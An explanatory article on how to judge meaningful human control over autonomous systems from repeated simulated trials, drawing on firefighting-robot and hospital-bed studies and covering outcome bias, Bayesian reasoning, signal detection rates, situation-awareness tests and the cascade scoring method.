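# Judging meaningful human control from repeated task trials

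## What is meaningful human control, and what would a trial of it look like?

Meaningful human control is a standard for autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. A system meets the standard when its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and can be traced to someone who understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it.

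The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch with no further human input. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, called for international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Many who took up the phrase left out the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, pointed out that the phrase could then refer to whole weapon systems or only to their critical functions, and urged its users to be explicit. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that in November 2026 the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate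 on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The idea has also spread beyond weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list work on automated cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and social media moderation.

### Tracking and tracing

For several years the phrase "meaningful human control" had wide support but no detailed theory behind it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied a theory, and later attempts to measure control have largely started from it. The paper draws on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, philosophers of free will who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. On this view, someone whose task is to press a button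 by reflex when a light goes on takes part in the process but does not control it, because they lack the necessary information and options.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their sense of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It means that if the reasons or the facts were different, the system would behave differently, and in the right way. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures without error, but by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon has to pass this sort of test twice. Its reading of the target must change if children are present, and its conduct must then change in line with its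 commander's reasons.

Whose reasons count depends on the setting. An automated car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, and it can stay under meaningful human control while disregarding its driver's private interpretation of them. Tracking reasons does not make a system good, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who, to gain an advantage, uses a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is unlawful even though the weapon tracks her reasons and the attack traces to her.

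The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Tracing fails when no one has both kinds of understanding, even if nobody intends any misuse. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are accountable for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

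### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing give engineers little practical guidance on what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who included engineers, philosophers and designers, therefore proposed four properties that are more practical, and applied them to two cases, an automated car and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The first proposed requirement for meaningful human control is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already define an operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather and traffic that the automation can handle. The moral version adds what the system ought to do in those conditions. For an automated car, this could include avoiding accidents, cutting travel time and giving older people more independence, and these aims can conflict.

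The people and the machine also need compatible models of the task and of each other. For example, if a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software registers the driver as in control, neither is controlling the car.

People's responsibility should also match their power. They should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. If a car warns its driver at the last second, the driver has full authority to brake but no real ability to do so. A manager who approves the hiring software's recommendations without looking into them has a similar problem.

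The remaining property is an explicit link between what the system does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. It has to work in both directions. In the hiring case, an employer should know when setting the pass mark that they are answerable for its effects, and anyone who later investigates a rejection should be able to trace it to that decision easily.

### Control before, during and after the event

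In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a morally sensitive situation arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. A guided torpedo is a clear example of prior control because humans make the moral decision before launch and the torpedo only carries it out. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature is harder to classify, because its programmers described the target less precisely and left more of the decision to the machine. Prior control allows time for deliberation but relies on information that may be out of date when the situation arises, while people exercising real-time control have current information but often no time to deliberate. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend that people make as many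 moral decisions as possible in advance and keep real-time control for late adjustments.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for what happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, such as accident reports and appeals against automated decisions. The distinction depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. A human inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of its control if managers treat the line and the inspector as one system, and part of its oversight if they treat them as two. Manheim and Homewood also class adversarial testing before deployment as oversight, so a programme of simulated trials, which assesses control but does not provide it, would presumably count as oversight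 too.

### A firefighting robot

The Rotterdam fire brigade already sends robots into buildings that are too dangerous for its crews, mostly under remote control. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a more independent robot that explores the building, puts out fires and makes the routine decisions. When it classifies a situation as morally sensitive, meaning that a choice could affect someone's welfare, rights or values, it passes the decision to a human operator. The operator supervises throughout and can take over any other decision as well. This spares the operator many small choices, but the robot will sometimes misclassify a situation. If it treats a sensitive decision as routine, the operator has to notice and step in.

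Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built a simulation of this kind of work. Participants supervised a robot in a building with 14 offices, several fires and several victims. The building could burn for 150 minutes before it collapsed, and each of those minutes lasted six seconds, so a run took at most a quarter of an hour. Four kinds of decision came up:

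- whether to switch between searching for victims and fighting the fire
- whether to extinguish or evacuate first when a mildly injured victim lay in a burning office
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

To sort these decisions the robot computed a score for moral sensitivity, on a scale from zero to six, using formulas that the researchers had fitted to the ratings of 54 people. For the rescue decision the formula was

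M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

where R is the number of minutes left before collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. The robot passed a decision to the operator only if the score exceeded a threshold. The 54 people had also said how comfortable they would be with a machine deciding, and their comfort turned negative at a score of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues took 4.2 as the appropriate threshold and then deliberately departed from it, setting one version of the robot at 3.5 and another at 5.0.

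Suppose an operator supervises the robot with the threshold of 5.0 in a building with three victims. The run below is invented, but its scores come from the published formulas.

Early on, the robot finds a mildly injured man in a burning office. The smoke is spreading slowly and the robot has already located the source of the fire. The score for "extinguish or evacuate first" is 0.91, so the robot makes the decision itself. With 40 minutes left, it reaches a critically injured woman far from the source, and the temperature is now above the safety limit. The score is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. That is above 4.2, so by the survey's standard a human should decide whether to risk firefighters' lives for her. But it is below 5.0, so the robot keeps the decision and sends the operator a message saying so. The operator can still take the decision back with a button, if they read the message and see what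 is at stake. With 20 minutes left, the robot finds the third victim in the same circumstances. The score has risen to 5.47, so the robot hands the decision to the operator.

The building, its victims and fires, and the robot's settings make up the *scenario*, a specified situation that an experimenter can run many times. A *trial* is one run of the scenario with a given robot and operator. The moment with 40 minutes left is a *critical event* because the human must act then to prevent a wrong result, in this case a machine making a decision that belongs to a person. The robot sorted the other two decisions correctly, so neither needed correction.

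The *outcome* is the trial's result, scored by a rule the experimenter fixed in advance. The rule might cover only whether the operator took the decision back. It might also cover what the operator then decided, or whether the firefighters reached the woman or had to turn round. These measures need not agree, since the robot could keep the decision and bring about a successful rescue while the operator was looking at something else. Verhagen and colleagues, after a discussion with five experts, recommended collecting outcomes over multiple simulations.

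### How much control, and whose?

A treaty that prohibits weapons outside meaningful human control requires a yes-or-no judgment about each weapon, but people who try to measure control mostly treat it as a matter of degree. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that assessing whether a system stays within its moral domain is "not a binary check". Two of the five experts in the firefighting discussion called control a spectrum, and the others seemed to agree. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method, developed for automated driving, that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The firefighting simulation used a version of this method with scores from 0 to 1.

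Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They present tracking as a condition a system must satisfy, but accept that in practice someone may have to set a threshold for how reliably it must respond. This seems the most workable view. Trials can show that operators recover more decisions from one robot than from another, but how many they ought to recover is a moral and legal question, and the experts were wary of using a cut-off score to settle it.

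People also disagree about whose control a trial should look for. Some participants in the weapons debate insist that an operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others hold that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow proper targeting procedures beforehand, even if no operator is involved in the attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat control as something that emerges from the decisions of several people over a longer period. One of the firefighting experts thought it was enough if either the operator or the robot's designer could meaningfully influence the situation.

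If the designers use prior control to lower the robot's threshold from 5.0 to 3.5, the decision about the woman in the burning building goes straight to the operator and the critical event disappears. The operator has done nothing to cause this, so there is nothing to score at that moment if only the operator's interventions count, but the change is an improvement in control if the designers count too. Scoring the operator alone also misplaces blame for failures. When an operator overlooks a decision because the robot has sent too many messages, such a score blames someone who did not choose how many messages the robot would send.

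## Why can one good or bad outcome mislead?

The advice to judge control over many simulated runs comes from a single online discussion among five experts, which lasted about an hour and a half. Verhagen and colleagues held it for their 2024 paper on firefighting robots. Two of the experts were from computer science, and one each from engineering, law and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. All five had published on meaningful human control, four of them on how to measure it.

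The researchers gave the group six statements worded to provoke strong reactions. One was that a robot is still under meaningful human control if its operator knows a decision is morally sensitive but is too overloaded to step in. All five group members disagreed, and one objected that such a system is operating "outside of what is reasonable to expect for that person". A single researcher then coded the transcript and grouped the codes into themes. This method, reflexive thematic analysis, treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work and does not aim for agreement with a second coder.

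When the group discussed whether an operator's interventions are a sign of control, two experts thought that a single situation or outcome was not enough to judge by. One said that a human who is in control may simply make an error and that "sometimes in isolation a situation can be a bit misleading", but that enough situations would give a very good overall picture. Another participant added that a system under meaningful human control can still produce very questionable results. One expert doubted that outcomes were the right thing to assess at all, but eventually accepted them as possible indirect evidence.

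Five people from one small field cannot establish much. Nobody in the group said how many simulations would be enough, and nobody tested the claim that enough of them give a good picture. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that it can be better to repeat a focus group with new experts until nothing new comes up, but say they held only one because they wanted the view of a specialised field. The central point still holds regardless of the number of experts, because it needs only a coherent example of control with a bad outcome or of a good outcome without control, and firefighting provides examples of both.

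### Four combinations of control and outcome

Control and outcome often go together. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps the decision about sending in firefighters for a critically injured victim. An attentive operator takes the decision back, sees that the temperature is above the safety limit, has the robot put out a large fire first and then sends in a crew, who bring the victim out. Control is present and the outcome is good. In another run, the operator is buried in messages and overlooks the decision. The robot sends the crew straight in, and they have to turn back without the victim. This time control is absent and the outcome is bad, so judging control by the outcome would be correct in both runs.

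The inattentive operator can also get a good outcome through luck. Suppose a mildly injured victim is in a burning office, the smoke is spreading fast and nobody has found the source of the fire. Firefighting guidelines then call for evacuating the victim first, but the robot starts extinguishing the fire and the operator does not notice. In Verhagen and colleagues' simulation, extinguishing first sometimes brings iron down from the roof, which blocks the exit. If no iron falls, the victim gets out just as they would have with a competent operator.

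If the machine needs no help, a good outcome can occur without either luck or control by the operator. When the robot sorts every decision correctly and follows the guidelines, the victims get out whether the operator is supervising or asleep. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, warn that putting a human into the loop does not ensure a meaningful role for that person. On their view, a person's control is meaningful only if that person at least partly causes what happens. An operator whose absence would have changed nothing fails this test, although the robot's designers may pass it if their prior control counts.

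Something similar seems to have happened in the 2025 firefighting experiment. Verhagen and colleagues report that most of the 72 participants rescued every victim and all rescued at least 82%, with no difference between the more and the less autonomous robot. Yet when the more autonomous robot kept decisions that the researchers thought a human should make, participants took back only 27% of them on average. Nobody could have inferred this from the number of victims rescued. However, the researchers had deliberately made the task achievable, so the rescue figures had little room to vary.

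Control can also be present when the outcome is bad. An operator may take a decision back, understand what is at stake, and still misjudge whether the crew can get through. Or there may be no good option. If the building will collapse in 20 minutes and the temperature is above the limit, sending in firefighters endangers them and holding them back abandons the victim. An operator may fully understand this, and either choice could still end in a death. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that moral reasons do not always single out one best course of action when people weigh them against each other. Anyone who accepts only one choice as correct will therefore sometimes record a failure of control where an operator made a defensible decision.

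In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), 21 participants played a physician who assigned scarce hospital beds in a simulated pandemic with the help of an AI agent. A medical expert had already judged which decisions complied with the guidelines for each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left. Some participants apparently sent a severely ill but fairly fit patient to an ordinary ward, against the guidelines, to keep an intensive-care bed free for someone in worse condition. That decision counts as a violation when scored on its own, but it may have been good management of the whole group of patients. The researchers note that their design cannot confirm that participants used this strategy or that it worked. They also warn that a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence, so they regard compliance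 as weak evidence of control unless it is systematic and sustained.

Someone who judges control from a single outcome can therefore find control where there is none or miss control that exists. The first error leaves a person formally responsible for a machine they cannot influence, and this may go unnoticed until the machine makes a serious mistake. The second can lead an organisation to replace a capable operator or scrap a sound design after one bad outcome. The first error is probably more common, because the machines that people consider using mostly produce good outcomes and few people investigate a success.

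Accident investigations have the opposite bias because they start from bad outcomes. A driver who was looking at a phone while the car happened to steer correctly never appears in them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) object to judging control over automated cars from crash analyses, because these are indirect and do not capture how driver and automation interact from moment to moment.

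### Control as a disposition

One reason people can learn so little from a single outcome is that control is a disposition, a property that concerns what something would do under various conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, an operator controls a robot only if the robot would have behaved differently if the operator had had reason to want it to. A single run contains only one of the situations that matter.

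Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with an example about knowledge. Someone watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final leaves to make coffee. On returning, they see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had interrupted play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumed and Federer won. The viewer had a true belief and good grounds for it, but did not know that Federer had won, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Comparing the belief with the result would not reveal this problem. The tracking condition sets a similar requirement for machines, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be efficient, and even achieve morally worthy goals, without being under meaningful human control.

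This raises the question of how many other situations the system must handle correctly. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012, first published in 1998), Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three degrees of responsiveness to reasons. A strongly responsive person would act on a sufficient reason whenever there was one. Fischer and Ravizza reject this standard as too strict, since people who knowingly act against good reasons can still be responsible for what they do. A weakly responsive person would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation, which is too weak a standard. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who would have refrained from stealing for one particular reason. He meets the weak standard, but few people would call him responsible on that basis. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns" and settle on moderate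 responsiveness, which lies between the other two.

These degrees fit trials fairly well, although Fischer and Ravizza were not writing about machines. If an operator steps in once and the robot obeys, the operator and robot have together responded to one reason in one situation, which is weak responsiveness at most. If the operator fails once, that rules out strong responsiveness, but strong responsiveness is too strict a standard to require. Neither result shows whether the operator and robot would respond across a broad enough range of circumstances.

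Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns how the same decision-making process would have behaved at that moment if the reasons had been different, but experimenters can only observe how it behaves at other times. Operators learn, tire and grow suspicious between runs, so repeated trials are good evidence of a disposition only to the extent that it stays the same from one trial to the next.

Moderate responsiveness also sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help but cannot bring himself to go outside. An overloaded operator may similarly know that a decision is sensitive but be unable to get to it in time, while an inexperienced operator may not recognise it as sensitive at all. Neither operator intervenes, so an observer who records only outcomes cannot tell the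 two operators apart.

The experts in the focus group all thought it very important to know why an operator was unaware that a decision was sensitive. One said there would be no meaningful human control if the operator had no way to find out. Repeating trials does not by itself reveal the reason, because twenty decisions missed through overload give the same total as twenty missed through inexperience. This is one reason Verhagen and colleagues would also interview operators afterwards.

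### How far one outcome should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. For control, it reads

odds of control after the outcome = odds before × P(outcome if there is control) / P(outcome if there is no control)

where P stands for probability. The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the outcome favours control. If the outcome is equally probable with and without control, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

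In an invented but plausible example, a capable robot's runs end well with probability 0.95 when the operator is in control and 0.90 when the operator is not. An assessor starts with even odds, or a 50% belief, that the operator is in control. After one good outcome, the odds are 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, so the belief should rise to 51%. After one bad outcome, the odds are 0.05 / 0.10, or 1 to 2, so the belief should fall to 33%. The bad outcome changes the belief more, but it still leaves a one in three chance that the operator was in control.

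Evidence from good outcomes accumulates if the runs are independent, meaning that one run's result does not affect the probabilities in the others. Each good outcome multiplies the odds that the team has control by about 1.06, so it takes 56 in a row to reach 20 to 1, or a belief of about 95%. But a team with control would manage 56 in a row only about 6% of the time. With the expected one bad outcome in 20, it would need about 180 runs, nine of them bad, to reach the same odds.

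Evidence builds slowly because the machine usually does well by itself, so most runs would end the same way with or without control. Suppose the assessor looks only at runs in which the machine errs, and that an operator in control corrects the error with probability 0.8, while one without control happens to correct it with probability 0.1. Starting from even odds that the operator has control, one success raises the odds to 8 to 1, and two raise them to 64 to 1. Starting from the same even odds, one failure lowers them to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Two such successes are stronger evidence than 56 ordinary good outcomes. However, a reliable machine rarely errs, so experimenters may have to insert faults.

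The odds of 64 to 1 depend heavily on the figure of 0.1. Some operators take back every decision out of habit, without considering what is at stake. If operators without control corrected half the errors in this way, two successes would give odds of only about 2.6 to 1. Two of the experts in the focus group thought that unnecessary interventions matter little for meaningful human control, as long as the operator steps in when necessary. They may be right about what control is, but an assessor still needs to know how often an operator intervenes needlessly to judge how strong the necessary interventions are as evidence.

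The calculation also treats control as either present or absent. Most people who measure control think of it as a matter of degree, so it is better to read the two probabilities as describing two levels of control that an assessor wants to tell apart.

### When one result is enough

A single failure can be decisive for some claims. If a manufacturer states that its robot always stops on command, one ignored command refutes the claim, provided that the operator really gave the command, though no number of obeyed commands could prove it. One successful stop proves that the robot can be stopped in at least those conditions, which is useful to know if that was in doubt.

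One ignored command does not show how often a robot ignores commands. A robot that fails its only trial might ignore every command or only one in a thousand. Only more trials can narrow this range, and a confidence interval then expresses the remaining uncertainty. An army might still reasonably withdraw a weapon after one ignored order to abort because of the harm another failure could cause, even though the weapon might obey nearly every order.

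A single failure can also be enough to show whether the operator had control, if someone finds out why it happened. Suppose an engineer inspects the firefighting robot after a failed run and discovers that the button for taking back decisions has never worked for rescues. The engineer can conclude without further trials that the operator had no real-time control over those decisions. But the evidence comes from the inspection, which would have shown the same thing before the run.

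The same applies to real accidents. In 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski recounts that people asked whether the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed such cars on public roads or Uber itself should answer for the crash. His reading of the tracing condition requires more than picking out the driver afterwards. The driver must have had suitable training and a car in which it was technically feasible to act on that responsibility. An investigator can check both, but needs evidence beyond the collision itself.

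### How well a first choice predicted later ones

The probabilities in the Bayes example are invented, but real data exist on how well a person's first choice with a robot predicts their later ones. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed three experiments in which people searched buildings for threats with a simulated robot. The robot went in first and used imperfect sensors to recommend whether to put on protective gear. Wearing the gear took a little time, but meeting a threat without it meant dying in the game and losing far more time. The robots were right much more often than chance, so following their advice was usually sensible.

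Gurney and colleagues compared participants who followed the first recommendation with those who did not. They first modeled later compliance using only the experimental conditions, such as the kind of explanation the robot gave, and then added the first choice. The last two columns give the share of variation in later compliance that the model accounted for.

| Participants | Later choices | Extra compliance after following the first recommendation | Variation explained without first choice | Variation explained with first choice |
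|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 online workers | 23 | 8.6 points | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| 53 military cadets (49 in the analysis) | 119 | 4.3 points | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| 148 online workers | 44 | 11.5 points | 4.0% | 12.5% |

One choice was therefore informative. It predicted better than a 12-item questionnaire about people's general disposition to trust, which predicted nothing in two of the experiments. In the third, higher trust scores predicted less compliance, when they should have predicted more. But the first choice still left more than half of the variation unexplained among the 198 online workers, and more than four-fifths in the other two groups.

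The result for the cadets also looks fragile. Their compliance across all 15 buildings of the first mission did not predict anything about later missions. This may be because they worked with a different robot each time, and Gurney and colleagues also point to the small sample. It is still odd that the choice at the first building was predictive when all 15 choices together were not.

The group of 148 online workers provides a more useful comparison, because the robot made its first mistake at the sixth building for all of them. Those who followed its advice at the seventh complied 18.7 points more often over the remaining 38 buildings than those who did not. Adding this one choice to the model raised the variation explained from 3.7% to 22.0%. Using the average of all seven choices up to that point raised it only slightly further, to 22.3%. A single choice just after a mistake was about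 as informative as seven choices together, which fits the Bayesian point that some trials are far more informative than others.

Someone who follows a robot straight after it has made a mistake may have correctly judged that it is still reliable, or may be trusting it too much, so their compliance alone doesn't show that they have control.

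## What should be recorded in each trial?

An operator's choice to follow or overrule a robot says little about control unless the assessor also knows whether the robot was right. Verhagen and colleagues propose sorting operators' responses with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from background noise. In the firefighting task, the signal is a morally sensitive decision that the robot has wrongly kept for itself. Each decision the robot keeps then has one of four results:

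| | Sensitive decision (robot wrong to keep it) | Routine decision (robot right to keep it) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takes it back | Hit | False alarm |
| Operator leaves it | Miss | Correct rejection |

This table does not cover decisions that the robot hands over to the operator. Handing over a routine decision gives the operator extra work, but no machine has made a moral decision, so an assessor can count these cases separately.

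Verhagen and colleagues calculate two rates from the counts:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

true discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The hit rate is the share of critical events in which the operator steps in. The true discovery rate is the share of the operator's interventions that were necessary. Suppose the robot keeps 50 decisions, ten of which it should have handed to the operator. One operator takes back eight of those ten and two of the other 40, which gives 80% on both rates. Another takes back all 50, which gives a hit rate of 100% and a true discovery rate of 20%.

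The two experts who thought unnecessary interventions matter little would not count the 20% against the second operator. An unnecessary intervention is harmless because the person only makes a routine decision, whereas a miss leaves a moral decision to the machine.

An operator who takes back every decision may have no idea which ones are sensitive. A timer that pressed the button every few seconds would do just as well, but the tracing condition requires a person who understands the machine. Needless interventions also take up time, so in a busier run the same habit could cause misses. But an operator may take back routine decisions because they do not trust the robot yet. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat both too little and too much trust in a machine as problems, though early caution may be reasonable. A low true discovery rate is therefore a reason to question the operator, but it does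 not prove poor understanding. Verhagen and colleagues include both the hit rate and the true discovery rate in their proposed method, although the plan for their own experiment mentions only the hit rate.

The true discovery rate has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how often the robot errs. If the robot wrongly keeps only two decisions out of 50, the careful operator, behaving exactly as before, will average 1.6 hits and 2.4 false alarms. Their true discovery rate falls from 80% to 40%. The false alarm rate, which is false alarms divided by all routine decisions the robot kept, stays at 5%. Signal detection theory combines it with the hit rate in a measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of decision apart:

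d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful operator has a d′ of about 2.5, and one who takes back half of all decisions at random has a d′ of 0. The formula gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts usually adjust such rates slightly first. These calculations require the four counts, which the simulation software can log automatically.

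### Guidelines and personal values

A hit shows only that the operator took the decision back. They may then decide badly, so the record should include the decision and a standard for judging it. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) gives two such standards, official guidelines and the operator's own moral values, and adds the operator's feeling of control as a third measure. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) renamed the three measures normative, moral and subjective control, and tried them in the simulation of scarce hospital beds.

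For normative control, an outside expert judges which decisions comply with the guidelines, and the score is the proportion that do. The expert in the hospital simulation had worked as an ambulance nurse for over 20 years. He spent three hours going through 64 patient cards and marked each possible treatment (intensive care, an ordinary ward or home) as compliant or not. A patient could therefore have more than one acceptable treatment. The score does not depend on the participant's opinion of their own work or on whether the patient survived.

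The score depends on what the expert knew, and he never saw how many beds were free, so saving one for a later patient could count as a violation. Full compliance was also impossible at times, because there were only three intensive-care beds and more than three severely ill patients. A low score could therefore reflect a lack of beds as much as a lack of control. Van den Bosch and colleagues say that experts could have judged each decision in context, but this takes much more work, since every decision changes how many beds are left for the next patient. They also think several experts would have been better than one.

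Moral control is harder to score because the operator's values aren't written down. Van den Bosch and colleagues asked participants beforehand whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and home −1. The average scores were close to zero in every condition, which the researchers attribute mainly to their questions being too blunt to make people think about their values.

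The scoring may also be flawed. Participants were instructed to fall back on their own values only when the guidelines gave no clear answer, but the score was averaged over all 16 patients in a run. A participant who favoured married patients would apparently lose a point for sending a married patient home even if that patient was barely ill. A more basic problem is that a participant who believed men should have priority would earn a high score by discriminating against women. The score can show that a team followed its operator's values, but someone else has to decide whether the team should have followed them.

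Van der Waa and colleagues suggest the simpler method of asking operators afterwards whether they found the team's behaviour ethically appropriate. This avoids having to predict their values, but people may approve of a decision because it turned out well or because they made it themselves.

### Felt control

Van der Waa and colleagues found no validated questionnaire for control over an AI agent, so they wrote eight statements for people to rate from 1 to 5. The statements covered things such as time pressure, keeping an overview, and feeling responsible for the patients. They intended the ratings to prompt interview questions, not to serve as a measure on their own.

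Van den Bosch and colleagues used a similar questionnaire and came to doubt one of its statements, that the participant's decisions had distributed care well among all the patients. A participant who had no influence over the agent could still agree with this because the agent had done a good job. Others may have thought only of their own decisions. Participants also rated their control fairly high, although many told the experimenter they found the task difficult, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing.

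People tend to feel in control when things go well. In *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) reviews research on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions. In some experiments, computer assistance that improved people's performance also strengthened this feeling, even though it reduced their direct control. Tiebosch argues that this supports the tracking condition, because the assistance helped people do what they intended. That may be right, but an operator could then also give high ratings for control over a capable robot they had no way to stop.

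Memory is another problem, because people finish the task before rating how they felt during it. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest putting participants back in the same situation, having them make the decision again and interviewing them about it.

Low ratings are probably more useful than high ones because they can point to a specific fault that a designer can address. In a virtual reality study by van Diggelen and colleagues, soldiers working with a robot said they felt less in control when they didn't know what it was doing out of sight.

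### Situation awareness

An assessor can test what operators know by asking them questions that have right answers. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) pauses the simulation at random moments to ask these questions. The assessor works out what the operator needs to know to achieve each goal of the task, then writes questions about it. These cover what the operator has perceived, what they understand it to mean and what they expect to happen next. In the firefighting task, an assessor might ask where the injured victim is, whether it is safe to send in a crew, and whether it will still be safe in ten minutes. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Verhagen and colleagues would also ask about the robot, for example why it kept its last decision.

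Pausing to question the operator can distort the trial, because the pause gives an overloaded operator a rest and the questions hint at what to watch for. A random pause will also usually miss the critical event, so the score describes the operator's general awareness and may not apply to that event. Running some trials without pauses would show whether the pauses change the hit rate. An expert in the focus group described another test, in which the operator predicts what the robot will do in a given circumstance, and the assessor then lets the robot act and checks the prediction.

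An operator can also know exactly what is happening but have no time to act. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore group situation awareness with time and expertise under the heading "moral ability". In their view, a driver whose car hands over too late was never in control. The time available is easy to record as the interval between the robot's message and the last moment the operator could have stopped the robot. For people who exercise prior control, such as those who write the robot's instructions, the test is whether they could predict the situations it would meet.

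### The cascade method

The cascade method scores how well a system meets the tracing condition. Simeon Calvert and others devised it in 2019, and Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, explain how it works for automated cars. An assessor gives the people involved, such as the driver and the designers, scores from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

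1. the exertion of operational control
2. the involvement of a human
3. that person's ability to understand and use the system
4. their ability to understand their moral responsibility for it

Only the highest score on each aspect counts, on the grounds that one capable person may be enough. The assessor then works down the list and at each step carries forward the lowest score so far. If s₁ to s₄ are the highest scores on the four aspects, the "critical scores" are

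K₁ = s₁

K₂ = min(K₁, s₂)

K₃ = min(K₂, s₃)

K₄ = min(K₃, s₄)

and K₄ is the final score. A strong result late in the list can never make up for a weak one earlier. For a car that can switch between human and automated driving, the critical scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2. Someone or something was clearly operating the car and a human was involved, but the people concerned had a poor understanding of how the system behaves in practice and of their own responsibility.

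Taking the highest score on each aspect can combine scores from different people. For the weapon whose programmers knew its limits and whose commanders accepted responsibility for it, the programmers could score 5 on understanding the system and the commanders 5 on responsibility. The final score could then be 5, even though tracing fails. Requiring the scores for aspects 3 and 4 to come from the same person would prevent this.

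The original method relies on an assessor's judgement. Verhagen and colleagues adapt it to the firefighting robot's operator and add evidence from the trials:

| Aspect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operational control | How the design divides the work; the operator's felt control |
| Involvement | Expected involvement; SAGAT questions about the situation |
| Understanding and using the robot (the lower of two scores) | SAGAT questions about the robot for understanding; hit rate and true discovery rate for use |
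| Understanding moral responsibility | Interview; share of outcomes that follow firefighting guidelines |

Someone still has to decide how many points a hit rate of 60% is worth, and Verhagen and colleagues give no rule for this.

They illustrate the method with an overloaded operator whose critical scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one with 3, 3, 2 and 2. Judged by the final score, the overloaded operator is worse. But the scores behind these results might look like this (the numbers are invented to fit the example):

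| Score | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 3 | 3 |
| Involvement | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding the robot | 4 | 2 |
| Using the robot | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding responsibility | 4 | 2 |
| **Final score** | **0** | **2** |

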